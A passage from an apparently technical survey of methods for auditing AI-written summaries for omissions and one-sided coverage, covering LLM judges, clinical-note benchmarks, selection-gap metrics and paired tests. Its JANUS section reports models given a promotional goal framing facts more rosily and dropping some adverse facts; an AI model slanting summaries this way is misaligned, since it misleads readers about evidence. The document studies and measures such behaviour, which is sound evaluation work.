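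*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) addresses summaries that present disagreement as consensus. Its method extracts each critic's opinions on aspects such as plot and pacing from film reviews, then merges them into a single set before a language model writes the summary. A second model scores the summary from 1 to 10 on several questions, including whether it shows that critics disagreed (contrast) and whether it conveys how common each view was (prevalence). For a small Llama model, merging the opinions first raised contrast from 1.2 to 6.4 and prevalence from 1.3 to 6.6, compared with giving the model all the reviews at once. For a larger Qwen model, which already did well without merging, the gains were about 0.3.

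Separating contrast from prevalence is a good idea, because a summary can mention a disagreement and still misstate its size. The merging step looks riskier for evidence, because it chooses the set of opinions with the smallest total disagreement with the sources. In the falls example, "the drug reduces falls" conflicts with four studies and "the drug does not reduce falls" conflicts with six. If the program adds up the conflicts, it will choose the first statement and drop the null results before the summary is written.

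Companies that test their own chatbots tend to have a language model judge balance directly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one such evaluation, which covers five types of bias. One type is "asymmetric coverage", which The Decoder explains as favouring one side on ambiguous topics. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, and that asymmetric coverage was among the three most common types that remained. The 30% covers all five types, so it doesn't show how much asymmetric coverage fell.

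Such scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes having GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts from the company's own test of even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request. Passing such a pair misses an omission, because one side's request went unanswered.

### What should the target be?

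An auditor could score balance against any of three main standards: equal space for each side, space in proportion to the sources, or space in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

Equal space makes most sense when the question depends on values and neither side can be shown to be wrong. It also protects readers when the search misses studies. If the search misses studies G to J, every study left in the collection found a benefit, and Summary 1 matches that split perfectly. But the summary is still 0.69 from an even split, so the auditor can see that one side is missing. Balepur and colleagues consider the even target more important for debatable questions, but apply it only where "yes" and "no" are equally valid.

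They need that limit to avoid false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. Their example of a question to avoid is whether the earth is flat. A commentary on OpenAI's test, republished by NEPC, a US education policy centre, uses the same example to argue that giving both sides isn't the same as being unbiased. A scoring system that required an even split on every question would push a model towards false balance whenever the evidence is lopsided.

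Giving each side space in proportion to its share of the sources avoids the flat-earth problem, as long as few of the sources claim the earth is flat. This approach works best for opinions. Someone reading a summary of hotel reviews wants to know what most guests thought, and the auditor doesn't have to decide who was right. *REFER* (2025) takes this approach. One model counts how often each opinion occurs, a second compares the summary with those counts, and a third revises the summary to match.

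The number of sources on each side is often a poor guide to the evidence. Most citations in Greenberg's network supported the belief about muscle disease, although four of the original data papers supported it and six weighed against it. Even honest reviews can mislead by repeating each other. Li and colleagues imagine a product with 67% positive reviews that mostly repeat two points, and 33% negative reviews that make four different ones. A summary that kept to those proportions would have to repeat the praise or leave out some of the complaints.

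For a factual question, the strength of the evidence is the best target in principle. Suppose that the six falls studies with a benefit had 100 patients each and the four without had 900 each. Counting patients is a crude measure of strength, but it changes the result a great deal. If each citation stands for the same amount of space, the scores are:

| Target | Share for the benefit | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
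|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| In proportion to the studies | 60% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| In proportion to the patients | 14% | 1.95 | 0.36 |

Summary 2 looks balanced in the first row and clearly too favourable in the last. But someone has to grade the evidence, and a grader who dislikes a result can find a reason to mark it down. The auditor should therefore finalize the grades before seeing any summary and publish them with the score.

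The third target has another weakness. Measured against the patients, a summary that cited only the four null results would score 0.15, better than Summary 2. When the evidence is lopsided, a summary can score better by leaving out the weaker side than by giving it too much space. A distance score therefore needs a second rule requiring the summary to mention, at least briefly, every material finding on the weaker side.

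Stating the weight of the evidence in the summary resolves much of the dispute. For example, "Six small trials found fewer falls, but four trials with nine times as many patients each found no benefit" gives the two sides about the same space without misleading readers. None of the distance scores would account for this, because they count sources and labels but don't measure what the summary says about their relative strength.

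### What the scores miss

A stance label covers a whole document, but documents rarely take only one side. In an outline about electric cars from Balepur and colleagues, a single document supplies one argument in favour and three against. Any citation to that document counts towards the same side, whichever argument the summary uses. Huang and colleagues label news by publisher, which is even coarser.

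Giving each study a single label can make the score miss or miscount a harm, such as the kidney injury in study C. Study C is labelled "benefit" because it found fewer falls. If Summary 1 added the injury to its sentence about study C, its citations would be the same and neither KL distance would change. If Summary 2 added the injury and cited study C for it, the score would count a third study in the drug's favour. Summary 2's KL distance from the even target would rise from 0 to 0.02, so it would score as slightly less balanced after reporting a harm.

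Labelling each finding instead of each study, as the evidence inventory does, would fix that, but it takes more work.

Finer labels still wouldn't show how a summary treats the findings it includes. Suppose Summary 2 said that studies G and H found no benefit "but were probably too small to detect one", although all ten studies were the same size. It would still cite two studies on each side and score a perfect 0 against an even split, but most readers would think all the evidence favored the drug.

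## Can a language model acting as judge notice what is absent?

Most of the coverage and balance scores described so far use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output, for at least one step. A simpler omission check would give the judge the sources and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Dejl and colleagues' direct comparison did roughly that and worked well on pairs of short Wikipedia passages. On longer texts, judges have mostly done badly when asked this open question. They do better, but still not well, when given a list of facts to look for.

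### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the most basic form of noticing what is absent. Fourteen models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. A short program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 71.2 out of 100. GPT-4o averaged 42.0.

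Three models scored about 99.5 at finding stray lines inserted into poems, but 73.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 32.8 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 30.2 (GPT-4.1 mini) at finding deleted lines. The test itself explains part of this gap, because the stray lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem far more than a plausible false sentence would.

Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deleted lines because of how they process text. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh pieces of text by relevance, and a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. When the researchers put the words "missing line" at each gap, Claude's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find, which would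 help whatever the cause.

Later results make a hard architectural limit less likely. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, includes a rerun with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The first run went wrong on long prompts, but when the researchers repeated it in smaller batches, the model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code it scored only 23.4 or 44.7, depending on the prompt. With the better prompt it found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing, so the problem had become false alarms. The top models on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, are from early 2025, so their results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

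Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can catch selective omission in summaries, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A summary rewords its sources and deliberately leaves out most of their content, so the judge has to work out which of several hundred omissions matters.

### How often clinical notes leave things out

The best evidence on that harder task comes from AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Sebastian Fox and three colleagues at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. For one of these, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, researchers and medical residents read 11 scripted consultations aloud to two commercial products. The residents checked the 44 resulting notes for errors, and two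 reviewers classified each error as an omission, an addition, a wrong statement or misplaced text.

Medical advice shows a similar pattern. Reiter describes a study by Wu and colleagues of AI recommendations for 100 real cases. The advice could have caused serious harm in 23% of the cases, and 76% of those harmful responses were omissions.

These figures are shares of errors, so a product that makes few mistakes could still have a high share. Rates per note are even harder to interpret because they depend on how strict the checker is. In a companion study of three scribes, Fox and colleagues confirmed at least one failure of some kind in 31.3% of 565 notes. Changing the standard raised the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%.

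### Building notes with a known gap

To test whether a judge notices omissions, researchers need notes in which they know what is missing. The note a clinician wrote for the same consultation is an unreliable answer key, because it may also leave facts out. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind, but some notes also stated uncertain findings as facts, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

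The figures come from a single strict model, and the notes in the first collection are deliberately terse, so many of these discrepancies may be reasonable shortening. Even so, anyone who scores AI notes against clinicians' notes would mark some correct statements wrong and miss some real omissions.

They built their key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts in each consultation, three model critics checked the list, and another step repaired the clinician's note to match it. On consultations that people had written along with their own fact lists, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers then planted one error per note. They removed a fact in 298 cases and added or altered something in 202, which gave 500 pairs of a flawed note and its clean twin. (The tests below use 495 of them.)

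Removing a fact was often difficult. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to fully delete a fact failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

### Grading how much an omission matters

The benchmark also grades each missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, much as an auditor would have to do for an evidence inventory. Without written guidance, two AI models barely agreed on the grades, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect).

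Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with questions to ask in order:

1. Would a competent clinician reading the note do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, such as a missing allergy? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
4. Anything else is peripheral, and a grader torn between two grades takes the lower one.

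With the rubric, kappa was 0.66, but the rubric wasn't the only difference between the two runs. The first compared successive models from one company on 171 facts matched between separately written lists, while the second compared models from different companies on 683 identical items. When the researchers used the rubric with the original matching design, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, which is probably a fairer estimate of the rubric's effect.

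Agreement between models doesn't make the grades right. The rubric also made the grades harsher, raising one model's share of critical grades from 51% to 64%. An independent clinician who graded 12 findings from the companion study matched the rubric grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### Eight ways to ask the question

The main experiment compared eight judges, all running on the same GPT-family model. Each read the transcript and a note. Half checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and half also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked each judge either once or eight times, and combined the eight answers into one.

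Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The last two columns show results when the judge sees one note at a time, as it would in practice.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omitted | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
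|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
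| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Nobody asked the judges in the first four rows about omissions, so scores near 0.50 are what a faithfulness check should produce. The last four rows are the fair test because those judges were told to look for gaps. They scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content.

### Why better prompts didn't help

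Asking the single-question yes/no judge to check for completeness made it flag about four times as many notes with omissions, but also nearly four times as many clean notes. It therefore did not get much better at telling the two kinds of note apart.

Voting has a similar limit. Averaging eight answers removes some random variation, but it can't reveal much about an omission if each answer barely depends on it. For the scoring judge that checked completeness, asking eight times raised paired discrimination only from 0.59 to 0.63.

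Rewording the prompt helped in one case. Composo's own product uses the faithfulness judge mentioned earlier, whose prompt says that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line changed little and, if anything, made detection worse. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%. False alarms did not increase, but they were already at 12.1%, above the 10% that the researchers set as the maximum acceptable in a working product.

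They also tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a model read the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. In one search, the winning prompt raised paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but lowered it by 2.3 points on 47 new ones. In another, the gain on new consultations was 0.4 points, well within the noise.

Fox and colleagues argue that an open question gives the judge nothing to check. An omitted allergy, for example, leaves no sentence in the summary to compare with the transcript, so the judge has to think of the allergy unprompted.

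*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for chatbot answers to patients' questions. It tested three judge models, including GPT-5 Mini, with several rubrics. Excluding one setting whose answer key was circular, the probability that a judge ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

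Giving the judges worked examples mostly made them flag more. On one dataset with a simple three-point scale, Llama 3.3 got better at separating good answers from bad, improving from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini got worse, falling from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues describe this ability as flat, which isn't quite right for every model.

An auditor who records only verdicts would count a model and a clinician as agreeing even when they found different omissions. In the same study, when both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model's reason was the lack of one about pre-eclampsia.

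### Listing the facts before checking them

The fix is to replace one open question with many closed ones. For Summary 1 in the falls example, "Does this leave out anything important?" becomes questions such as "Does it say that study G found no benefit?" and "Does it mention the kidney injury in study C?"

Fox and colleagues built this as a series of separate steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts (about 39 per consultation).
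2. A second pass removes facts that are unsupported or duplicated and grades the rest for severity.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. Another check goes over the facts marked absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second version uses a single prompt, which GEPA wrote during one of the failed searches. Its main instruction is to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one. The judge couldn't do this during the search because it had no room to reason. When given that room, it scored nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, and the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

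| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per run |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quote from the transcript | A score below 10 |

Both clearly improve on the eight judges but still miss most omissions, so a note that passes may well leave something out. The separate steps are useful for an audit because each flag names a fact the auditor can look up, an advantage the detection rates don't measure.

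The last step, flagging a note if any critical fact is absent, caught far more omissions than the usual alternative of averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, like those Dejl and colleagues propose. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average. On a subset of the notes, with false alarms held at 2.1%, averaging caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% from the same verdicts.

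The list alone isn't enough either. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When they asked for a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking a closed question about each fact.

The separate steps did worse than any of the eight judges on added or altered content (0.66), because an invented statement doesn't remove any listed fact. An auditor who uses the separate steps still needs a faithfulness check.

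### What more reasoning changes

All eight judges ran with reasoning switched off and short answers, which Fox and colleagues chose to match the budgets that companies use in practice. Many current models do reason first, so this is a serious limit on the headline result. The researchers reran some of the prompts with a larger budget on 131 of the omission pairs:

| Method | No reasoning | High reasoning |
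|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, support and completeness | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The same judge, given the list of facts | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| The researchers' best hand-written omission prompt | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| The prompt that GEPA wrote | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Separate steps, one verdict per fact | 0.79 | not tested |

Reasoning closed about half the gap between the ordinary judge and the separate steps. It also improved detection of added content, so the asymmetry between detecting omissions and detecting additions remained.

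The table makes the single prompt weaker evidence that listing facts is what works. With the same budget, an ordinary prompt with no mention of a list told the pairs apart equally well. The single prompt was usable because it also gave clean notes a perfect score, and nobody tested whether the ordinary prompt would do the same.

The gap was even smaller on a second model family. When the researchers ran the ordinary scoring judge on a Gemini model, whose reasoning they couldn't switch off, it caught about 20% of the notes with omissions at false-alarm rates between 0.9% and 3.6%. In a direct comparison on that model at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, the separate steps caught 22.1% and the ordinary judge caught 16.5%. Listing facts still helped on this model, but the benefit may be much smaller on a stronger judge than the main experiment suggests.

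### The fact that survives somewhere else

Both versions fail to detect an omission when the fact missing from one part of a note still appears in another. In one test case, the examination section no longer records an abnormal finding, but the diagnosis still refers to it. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

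This may not be a failure, because a checker that looks for the fact anywhere in the note will find it, and a clinician who reads to the end probably will too. Fox and colleagues reply that in 90% of these cases the surviving mention is under a different heading, where someone looking for an examination result wouldn't expect it, so they suggest checking each section separately.

The equivalent in a cited summary would be to leave the kidney injury out of the paragraph on study C and mention it in a list of cautions at the bottom. An evidence inventory would count the injury as covered, which seems right if the question is whether the summary omitted it. None of these judges measures whether readers notice the injury, which is closer to Entman's point about salience.

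### From planted gaps to real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran both versions on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The companion study had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong with the other 174.

| | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
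| Single prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Thresholds set on the test notes, which each had one planted gap, were far too sensitive for real notes, which leave out many things. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the companion study missed. Resetting the threshold made the single prompt usable again, but the researchers didn't try this for the separate steps. The separate steps flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and a rough comparison of wording suggests that 34 of those flags named the confirmed fact. Anyone who adapts either version to research summaries should expect to reset the threshold on such summaries.

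The evidence for the repair is also narrow. The notes cover English-language outpatient care in the UK and US, and a consultation transcript is a single source that rarely contains contradictions, unlike a set of ten trials with conflicting results. Composo's commercial interest is a reason for caution, though the company has released the test pairs, prompts and judgements for others to check. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

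The test may also be circular, because the separate steps closely resemble how the researchers built the answer key. But a crude fact-listing method with different prompts separated the pairs about as well. A physician who didn't know which method had given which answer also sided with the separate steps over the best ordinary judge on all ten notes where the two disagreed, although that physician was Fox. When he graded ten of the facts that the program had called critical, he at first agreed on only one, though he considered all ten clinically material.

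### Do people notice more?

People may not do much better, although the gap between how well they catch omissions and other errors seems smaller. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each.

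With only four planted errors, Biro's experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and its physicians had no source document to compare the drafts against. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, suggests instead that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, because they have to recognise something that isn't there. Other published detection rates for human reviewers run as high as 92%, but on easier tasks.

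## How can an auditor show that omissions follow a direction?

A single summary can't show that a system's omissions lean one way, because chance alone can make it lopsided. A program that picked four of the 11 facts in the falls example at random would pick only favourable ones, as in Summary 1, about 4.5% of the time, and each of those summaries would look like proof of bias. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, make a similar point about political slant in chatbot answers. Each choice of emphasis or caveat may be defensible by itself, and the pattern shows only across many answers.

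### The selection gap

An auditor can measure the lean with the selection gap:

Selection gap = (favourable facts stated ÷ favourable facts in the inventory) − (adverse facts stated ÷ adverse facts in the inventory)

A summary's score is the share of favourable facts it states minus the share of adverse facts it states. The score runs from 1, when a summary states every favourable fact and no adverse one, to −1 for the reverse. Summary 1 scores 4/6 − 0/5 = 0.67, and Summary 2 scores 2/6 − 2/5 = −0.07. No four-fact summary of this inventory can score closer to zero than Summary 2, so its score is not evidence of a slant against the drug.

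The gap can reveal one-sided omissions that coverage misses. Adding the benefits in studies E and F to Summary 1 would raise its coverage but widen its gap to 1. Adding the kidney injury instead would narrow the gap to 0.47, though the stance-distance scores wouldn't register the addition.

Auditors should report coverage alongside the gap, because even a blank summary has a gap of zero. Phan and colleagues faced the same problem, since a chatbot can treat left-wing and right-wing topics identically by hedging on all of them. They therefore also scored how helpful the answers were.

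An average gap over many summaries shows that omissions lean one way, but not why. Paired tests can help with the second question.

### Changing the instructions

A paired test can give the system the same evidence twice and change only what the operator wants. Giannouris and colleagues built JANUS this way, with 160 invented scenarios spread evenly over eight fields, such as finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, somebody faces a decision, and the model receives three favourable and three adverse facts in the same shuffled order in both runs. In the neutral run, the model's instructions are to write a short summary to support the decision. In the other run, the instructions include a role and a goal, but nothing about leaving facts out. For example, the model might be an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join a health plan.

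The researchers ran 12 model configurations, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. Each of the five scores below is the change from the neutral run to the run with a goal.

| Measure | What a positive score means | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The selection gap moved towards favourable facts | −0.004 to 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Favourable facts got a larger share of the words | −0.028 to 0.146 | 0.056 |
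| Ordering | Favourable facts came earlier | 0.035 to 0.171 | 0.106 |
| Specificity | The summary lost more of the source's numbers | −0.005 to 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Framing | The wording suited the goal better | 0.146 to 0.305 | 0.202 |

The measures use different scales, so a framing score of 0.2 can't be compared directly with a selection score of 0.006. But the change in framing was statistically significant for all 12 configurations and the change in ordering for 11, while selection barely changed.

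In one pair of summaries of a health plan, both include all six facts, but the one written with a goal presents them more favourably. It describes an $8,900 limit on a family's yearly costs as "just $8,900" and the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". Two annotators compared the 25 pairs with the highest overall scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary had the goal. In 56% of their judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones, they said the summary with the goal gave a rosier impression than the evidence warranted.

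The selection result is harder to interpret because six short facts fit easily into a summary. The models included all six in 97% of the neutral summaries and 93% of those with a goal. Even if every fact missing from the summaries with a goal had been adverse, the average gap would have been only 2.6 points. JANUS therefore shows that a sales goal rarely makes these models drop facts they have room for, but it doesn't show what they would do with 60 facts and room for ten. Alemohammad and colleagues saw their models' preference for certain papers only when they capped the number of citations, so a version of JANUS with more facts or a tight word limit might well produce a different result.

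Even with plenty of room, the summaries leaned slightly towards omitting adverse facts when the model had a goal. Missing adverse facts rose from about 23 to 85 out of 5,760 (coverage fell from 99.60% to 98.52%), while missing favourable facts rose from about 40 to 66 (99.31% to 98.85%). Some of the rise in missing adverse facts may be measurement error, because a small Qwen model matched the sentences to the facts, and in a manual check it missed 11 of the 65 matches that people found. It would probably miss adverse facts in softened wording most often.

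The neutral instructions in JANUS also told the model to use only the facts provided, while the others didn't, and this difference could have caused the lean. Giannouris and colleagues deleted that sentence and repeated the neutral runs for two small models. The selection scores were 0.023 for Qwen3 8B and 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B, both statistically significant, so the extra sentence doesn't explain the lean in those two models.

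They also told the models not to omit any of the facts or soften their risks. Llama's selection score fell from 0.031 to 0.002 and Qwen's from 0.015 to 0.010, and both models' framing scores fell by almost two-thirds. This worked better than asking for accuracy did for Peters and Chin-Yee or asking for unbiased answers did for Dai and colleagues, perhaps because the instruction specified what to avoid.

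Subtracting the neutral run cancels out any bias present in both runs. A system that dropped the harms regardless of its instructions would get a selection score of zero. To detect such a bias, an auditor has to change the evidence rather than the instructions.

### Reversing a result

Study G found that the drug did not reduce falls. An auditor could write a second version that reports it did, with the same title, methods, sample size and length, and have the system summarise the ten studies many times with each version. Suppose the summaries mention study G in 70% of runs when it reports a benefit and 40% when it doesn't. The difference must come from the result itself, since the study's quality, length and position are the same in both versions.

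A language model can do the rewriting. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, uses a prompt that requests opposite findings but keeps the title format, study design and methods unchanged. Somebody still has to read the output, because if the rewritten conclusion reports a benefit but the figures above it don't show one, it would be reasonable for a summary to leave the study out.

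Reversing one study also changes the balance of the evidence, from six against four to seven against three. This could affect the summary, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to over-represent whichever opinion most product reviews held. Reversing all ten studies keeps the split at six against four, but studies A to F now find no benefit and G to J find one. A system biased towards positive findings will now favour G to J instead of A to F, whereas one biased towards the majority view will still favour A to F.

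Well-known studies make poor test material, because the model may remember the real result. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) measures reliance on memory by overwriting one or two values in real data tables so that they contradict common knowledge, then recording whether each answer follows the table, the true value or neither. If an auditor reversed the result of a famous trial and the summary left it out, the reason might be that the text conflicted with what the model remembered, rather than the direction of the result. Obscure or invented studies avoid most of this problem.

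### Swapping the person described

Swap tests keep the findings the same and change the person they describe. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the care records of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 rewrote each record to change the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded records that wouldn't make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

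Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, used words for physical health 15,065 times in its summaries about men and 14,391 times in those about women, a difference of nearly 5%. The difference was 8% for mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on either. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

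A difference like that could mean that the model left out the woman's diagnoses or that it invented the man's. Rickman checked by searching the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. Together, the four models had nearly 1.6 million chances to add a term that wasn't in the record and did so 18 times, so omission is the much more likely explanation.

The study also shows why auditors should test their instruments first. Rickman considered three programs that score how positive a text is, but dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the records even before a model had summarised them. Using that program could have made the summaries look biased when the bias came from the program itself.

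Word counts don't directly measure omitted facts, though. Gemma used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes". In a summary capped at 50 tokens, that opening takes up room that a diagnosis could have filled. Some health words may therefore be missing from women's summaries as a side effect of this phrasing, but those summaries are less informative whatever the cause.

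To test summaries of research, an auditor would naturally swap the name of the funder or the manufacturer. If the system drops the kidney injury more often when the drug belongs to a famous company, the evidence can't explain the difference, because only the name changed. Political topics are harder to swap cleanly. Phan and colleagues compare answers about counterparts such as Obama and Reagan, but the two presidents did different things, so an honest writer wouldn't treat them identically.

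### Removing a source or a fact

In a removal test, the auditor takes out a source, runs the system again and compares the summaries to see whether that source had any influence. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a system that leaves out each source in turn and writes a draft from the rest. The system uses these drafts to score how reliable the sources are, but an auditor could use the same procedure to look for sources that make no difference.

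Removing one study at a time can mislead, because studies overlap. If the summary's only finding is that the drug reduced falls, removing study A changes nothing, since B to F found the same. Removing all the studies on one side is more informative. If the summary stays the same without G to J, the studies with null results, then none of those results affected it.

The auditor also has to make sure the system can't retrieve the removed source elsewhere. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research agent on 50 questions whose answers each depended on one paper, with and without that paper. The researchers blocked outside requests because the agent could have fetched the missing paper from a scholarly database. The agent still answered some questions correctly without the paper, using related papers or what the model had learned in training.

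Two runs on identical sources will also differ, because models vary their wording and sometimes their choice of facts. An auditor needs to measure that difference before attributing a change to the missing source. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of measurement by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

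Karkehabadi and colleagues apply the same idea to a single fact, without asking for a new summary. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, keeps the summary fixed, alters the fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. The first step is to calculate the summary's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word):

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Here S is the summary, T is its number of tokens, X is the source and sₜ is the token at position t. The probabilities come from a language model that reads the source and then the summary, one token at a time. The second step replaces the fact to make an altered source, X′, and takes the difference:

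Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

One source reported that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. If the summary repeats that figure, replacing it in the source with "two thirds" makes the summary less likely, so Δ is large. If the summary says only "a large share", Δ should be close to zero. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements.

The researchers tested COVERAGE-TRACE on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary stated a fact and the other omitted it. They report AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher omission score to a random summary that omits its fact than to a random one that states it, so guessing would score 0.5. With four open models, COVERAGE-TRACE scored 0.764 to 0.825. The best alternative that used only the text scored 0.640. When the researchers altered the wrong fact, using replacements meant for other examples, scores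 fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the particular fact.

It also responds to wording. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed which summary appeared to omit the fact. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless rewrites, AUROC fell to 0.591–0.624. The fairest comparison is with the version that uses one replacement, which scored 0.713–0.779, though four pairs had no usable rewrite and dropped out. Much of the signal apparently comes from words that the summary shares with its source, so a summariser that paraphrases heavily could appear to omit facts it included.

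An auditor could run the method on every fact in an inventory and compare the two sides, but if the method makes more errors on one side, it might create a false gap. With one replacement, AUROC was 0.888 for quantities and 0.766 for qualifications, in groups of only 20 and 24 pairs. If a set of trials reports benefits as percentages and harms as qualifications, the method would judge the benefits more accurately. The test also used at most 3,500 characters of each source, far less than the length of ten trial reports. One practical advantage is that an auditor can use an open model to check a closed product, because the model supplying the probabilities needn't be the one that wrote the summary.

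### How many summaries are enough?

Suppose an auditor tests a system on 20 questions, each with six favourable and six adverse facts. The summaries keep 84 of the 120 favourable facts (70%) and 60 of the 120 adverse ones (50%), a selection gap of 20 points. If every fact is independent, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/120 + 0.5 × 0.5/120) = 0.062

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 8 to 32 points. That looks like solid evidence of a bias.

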